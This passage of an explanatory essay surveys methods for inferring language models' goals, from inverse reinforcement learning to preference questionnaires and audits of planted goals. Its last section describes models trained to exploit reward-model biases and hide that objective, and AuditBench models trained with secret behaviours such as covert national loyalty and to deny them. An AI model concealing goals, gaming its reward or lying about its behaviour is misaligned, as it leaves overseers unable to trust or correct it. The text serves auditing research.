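*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that utilities representing the same preferences can differ by a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant. This ambiguity is harmless because it never leads to a different choice. Scores of 0 and 1 for the two plans, for example, would express the same preferences as 2 and 10.

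Finding out which feature is the goal requires connecting the features to what the model chooses. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about minds in general: nearly every theory of desire appeals to dispositions to act as well as to internal representations. Hänni's post also describes a rule that involves choice. A system that picks the best of several options should value its present situation as highly as the best option. If the model is about to choose plan B, the expected number of patients is 10, the higher of 2 and 10, while the expected sum left over is 1, the lower of 7 and 1. The rule therefore favours the number of patients as the goal. But it would equally favour money spent, and separating the two would require a plan that spends a lot and treats few people.

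A model that predicts what the charity's accountant will choose may also have a feature for the accountant's interests, and that feature could obey the same rule, much as some probes for truth tracked Alice's opinion. So a researcher has to link the feature to the model's own choices, for example by changing the feature and checking whether the model then recommends something else. Hänni suggests using prompts or fine-tuning to make the model's preferences more prominent in its activations. This might work, but fine-tuning could also create the preference researchers hoped to find.

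### What behaviour leaves open

If choices distinguish one goal from another, perhaps researchers could ignore the activations and infer goals from behaviour alone. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward in the long run. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the policy.

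In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. For instance, if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a definite answer, but the observed behaviour doesn't show that the answer is right.

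Suppose a robot keeps pressing a button that opens the door to its charger. Its reward might come from pressing the button or from reaching the charger. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how large this ambiguity is. With 100 situations and 4 possible actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The robot's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, has only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each situation. We can therefore assign any long-run value to being in each situation, and some reward function will fit both those values and the policy.

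Watching the robot in a building where a different button opens the door would help. Cao and colleagues prove that a researcher can recover the reward function, up to a constant, by observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or by observing two agents that share a reward function but discount the future at different rates. The proof assumes that the reward function stays the same, and that an action becomes about 2.7 times as likely whenever its long-run value rises by a fixed amount λ relative to the alternatives. The researcher must also know λ. Nobody has shown that a language model chooses in this way.

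*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what other kinds of evidence cannot determine about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. The table gives four of its results.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
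| How often an agent takes each action, if it takes worse actions less often by a known formula | Moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average; bringing reward forward or putting it off |
| How often a judge prefers one stretch of behaviour to another, if close calls lead to more mistakes by a known formula | Only the reward for impossible events |
| Choices between lotteries over whole courses of behaviour | The scale of the rewards; bringing reward forward or putting it off; the reward for events the agent can never reach |

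The judge's mistakes are useful because their frequency reveals how much better one behaviour is than another. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal only which is better. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of evidence reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something the other doesn't. But most kinds leave similar ambiguities in any one environment, so they too recommend observing several environments.

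Ambiguity about rewards usually doesn't matter for reproducing the best behaviour in the same environment, but people worry about a model's goals mainly because of what it might do in new situations. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Rewards of 3 and 3 for the rooms have the same average as −94 and 100, so we can't tell from the policy which pair is correct. If the first room is then locked, so that the action always leads to the second, the reward for the action could be 3, 100 or almost anything else. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the effects of actions have changed, provided that rewards may depend on an action's result.

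All these results assume that the agent is good at achieving its goals, or at least that it makes mistakes in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A chess program that plays excellent moves might have the goal of winning and plan well, or it might have the goal of losing and plan as badly as possible. Watching it play more games, or different ones, can't rule out the second description.

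We can't reject the second description as needlessly complicated, because it is just the first with a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner, so the two are about equally simple. The simplest descriptions may be even worse, such as that the program wants nothing and just makes these moves. A believable account of human preferences would have to include details of people's biases, which makes it more complex than these trivial ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we can't learn these from observation.

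Looking inside the chess program doesn't remove the problem by itself. Suppose researchers find a number that is higher for positions closer to victory, and the program always picks the move that leads to the highest number. They would naturally conclude that the number represents how good a position is. Someone could still insist that it represents how bad the position is, and that the program seeks out bad positions. This is silly, but only because we assume that a system's goal is something its choices tend to bring about. That assumption seems safe for a system that usually succeeds, but much less safe for one that often fails.

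### Asking a model what it prefers

The best-known attempt to measure the goals of language models, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The study asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always said "A" would appear indifferent.

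They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to obeying the mixing rule, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the possible winners of an election. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting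 to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. One disturbing result was that GPT-4o's answers implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

This method has the anchors that Hänni's search lacks. The researchers know what each outcome is because they described it, and they know which one the model picked. They could use the same anchors for a goal that nobody had planted, if they thought to ask about the right outcomes. The probes don't provide separate evidence about goals, because the researchers trained them on utilities fitted to the same answers. The main doubt is whether picking a letter in a questionnaire has much to do with what a model does elsewhere.

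Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. The model may still have such a preference, because training may have taught it to give neutral answers. Mazeika and colleagues also noted that its answers may show no favouritism when it is asked directly. But a forced choice can make a slight, consistent lean look like a strong preference, so the rate of ten lives to one may greatly exaggerate how much nationality matters in the model's preferences.

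A more direct test is whether a model works harder for what it says it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the utilities of seven models in much the same way. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. That outcome was sometimes high in the model's own ranking and sometimes low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

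The entries with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could evidently do better work, because a plea to make a real effort raised the win rate to 76.8%. The promised outcomes also had some influence, since entries that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. Perhaps the models didn't take the sponsor's promise seriously, or perhaps wanting an outcome affects which actions they choose but not how well they write. Still, if a high utility meant that a model was trying to bring an outcome about, the preferred outcome should have had at least some effect on the win rate.

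Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, inferred models' preferences from how they played three games. In these games, such as sharing a limited resource, what is best for one player can be bad for the group or the environment. From a model's moves, they estimated how much weight it gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. They also estimated how it made decisions, including how often it looked only one step ahead and how strongly it tended to repeat its last move. Preferences measured with 15 standard tests from behavioural economics and similar fields didn't consistently predict the models' play, but what they learned from one game helped to predict play in the others.

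This approach avoids two of the problems with inferring goals from behaviour, because it uses several environments and makes explicit assumptions about the planner. The anchors are the rules of the games, which determine what each move does to the payoffs and the environment. They would also be available for an unplanted goal, but only if that goal concerned one of the four things the researchers chose to measure. If a model were really trying to please the experimenter, the method would still assign it a weight for each of the four. Those weights might predict its moves well until it met a game where pleasing the experimenter required different moves.

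### Finding a goal that someone planted

Checking an answer about a model's goals requires knowing the right answer, so some researchers plant a goal in a model and ask others to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes one such experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a program that scores a language model's answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then tried to discover it by questioning the model, using interpretability tools and searching its training data.

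Several teams identified both the objective and the particular biases, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed. The data served as an anchor because they described or illustrated, in ordinary language, what the model's trainers wanted it to learn. Reading them was a much more direct way to find the goal than working out what a feature in the activations stood for.

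A developer would usually still have the training data for a model whose goal wasn't planted, though outside auditors might not. But nobody would have designed those data to teach the goal. The data would show what training had rewarded, and several goals can earn the same reward, as with the robot that presses a button to reach its charger. Suppose training rewards a model for answers that users rate highly. The model might learn to help users, to flatter them or to raise the rating by any available means. If all three goals earned the same ratings throughout training, searching the data would suggest each as a candidate but wouldn't show which one the model had acquired.

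Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and to deny it when asked. They then built an AI agent to investigate the models with various tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. The anchors here were inputs and outputs whose meaning anyone could read. Auditors could use the same kind of evidence to look for an unplanted goal, but it would work only if some prompt led the model to act on the goal while they were watching. A model that favoured one country only when it had real authority over a budget might show no sign of this in any conversation.

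The agent's success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. It found the behaviour more easily in models trained on artificial documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and less easily in models that were better trained not to confess. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly argues that how well interpretability works on models with planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method. A success rate for planted goals is therefore a poor guide to the rate for goals that arise by accident, because nobody knows which planting method, if any, produces similar goals.

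The experimenters also knew the correct answers, so they could score the agent's guesses. Auditors of an ordinary model would have to test a guess another way, such as by putting the model in new situations where rival goals would lead to different choices. If they found nothing, the model might have no hidden goal, or they might never have tried the situation that would reveal it.
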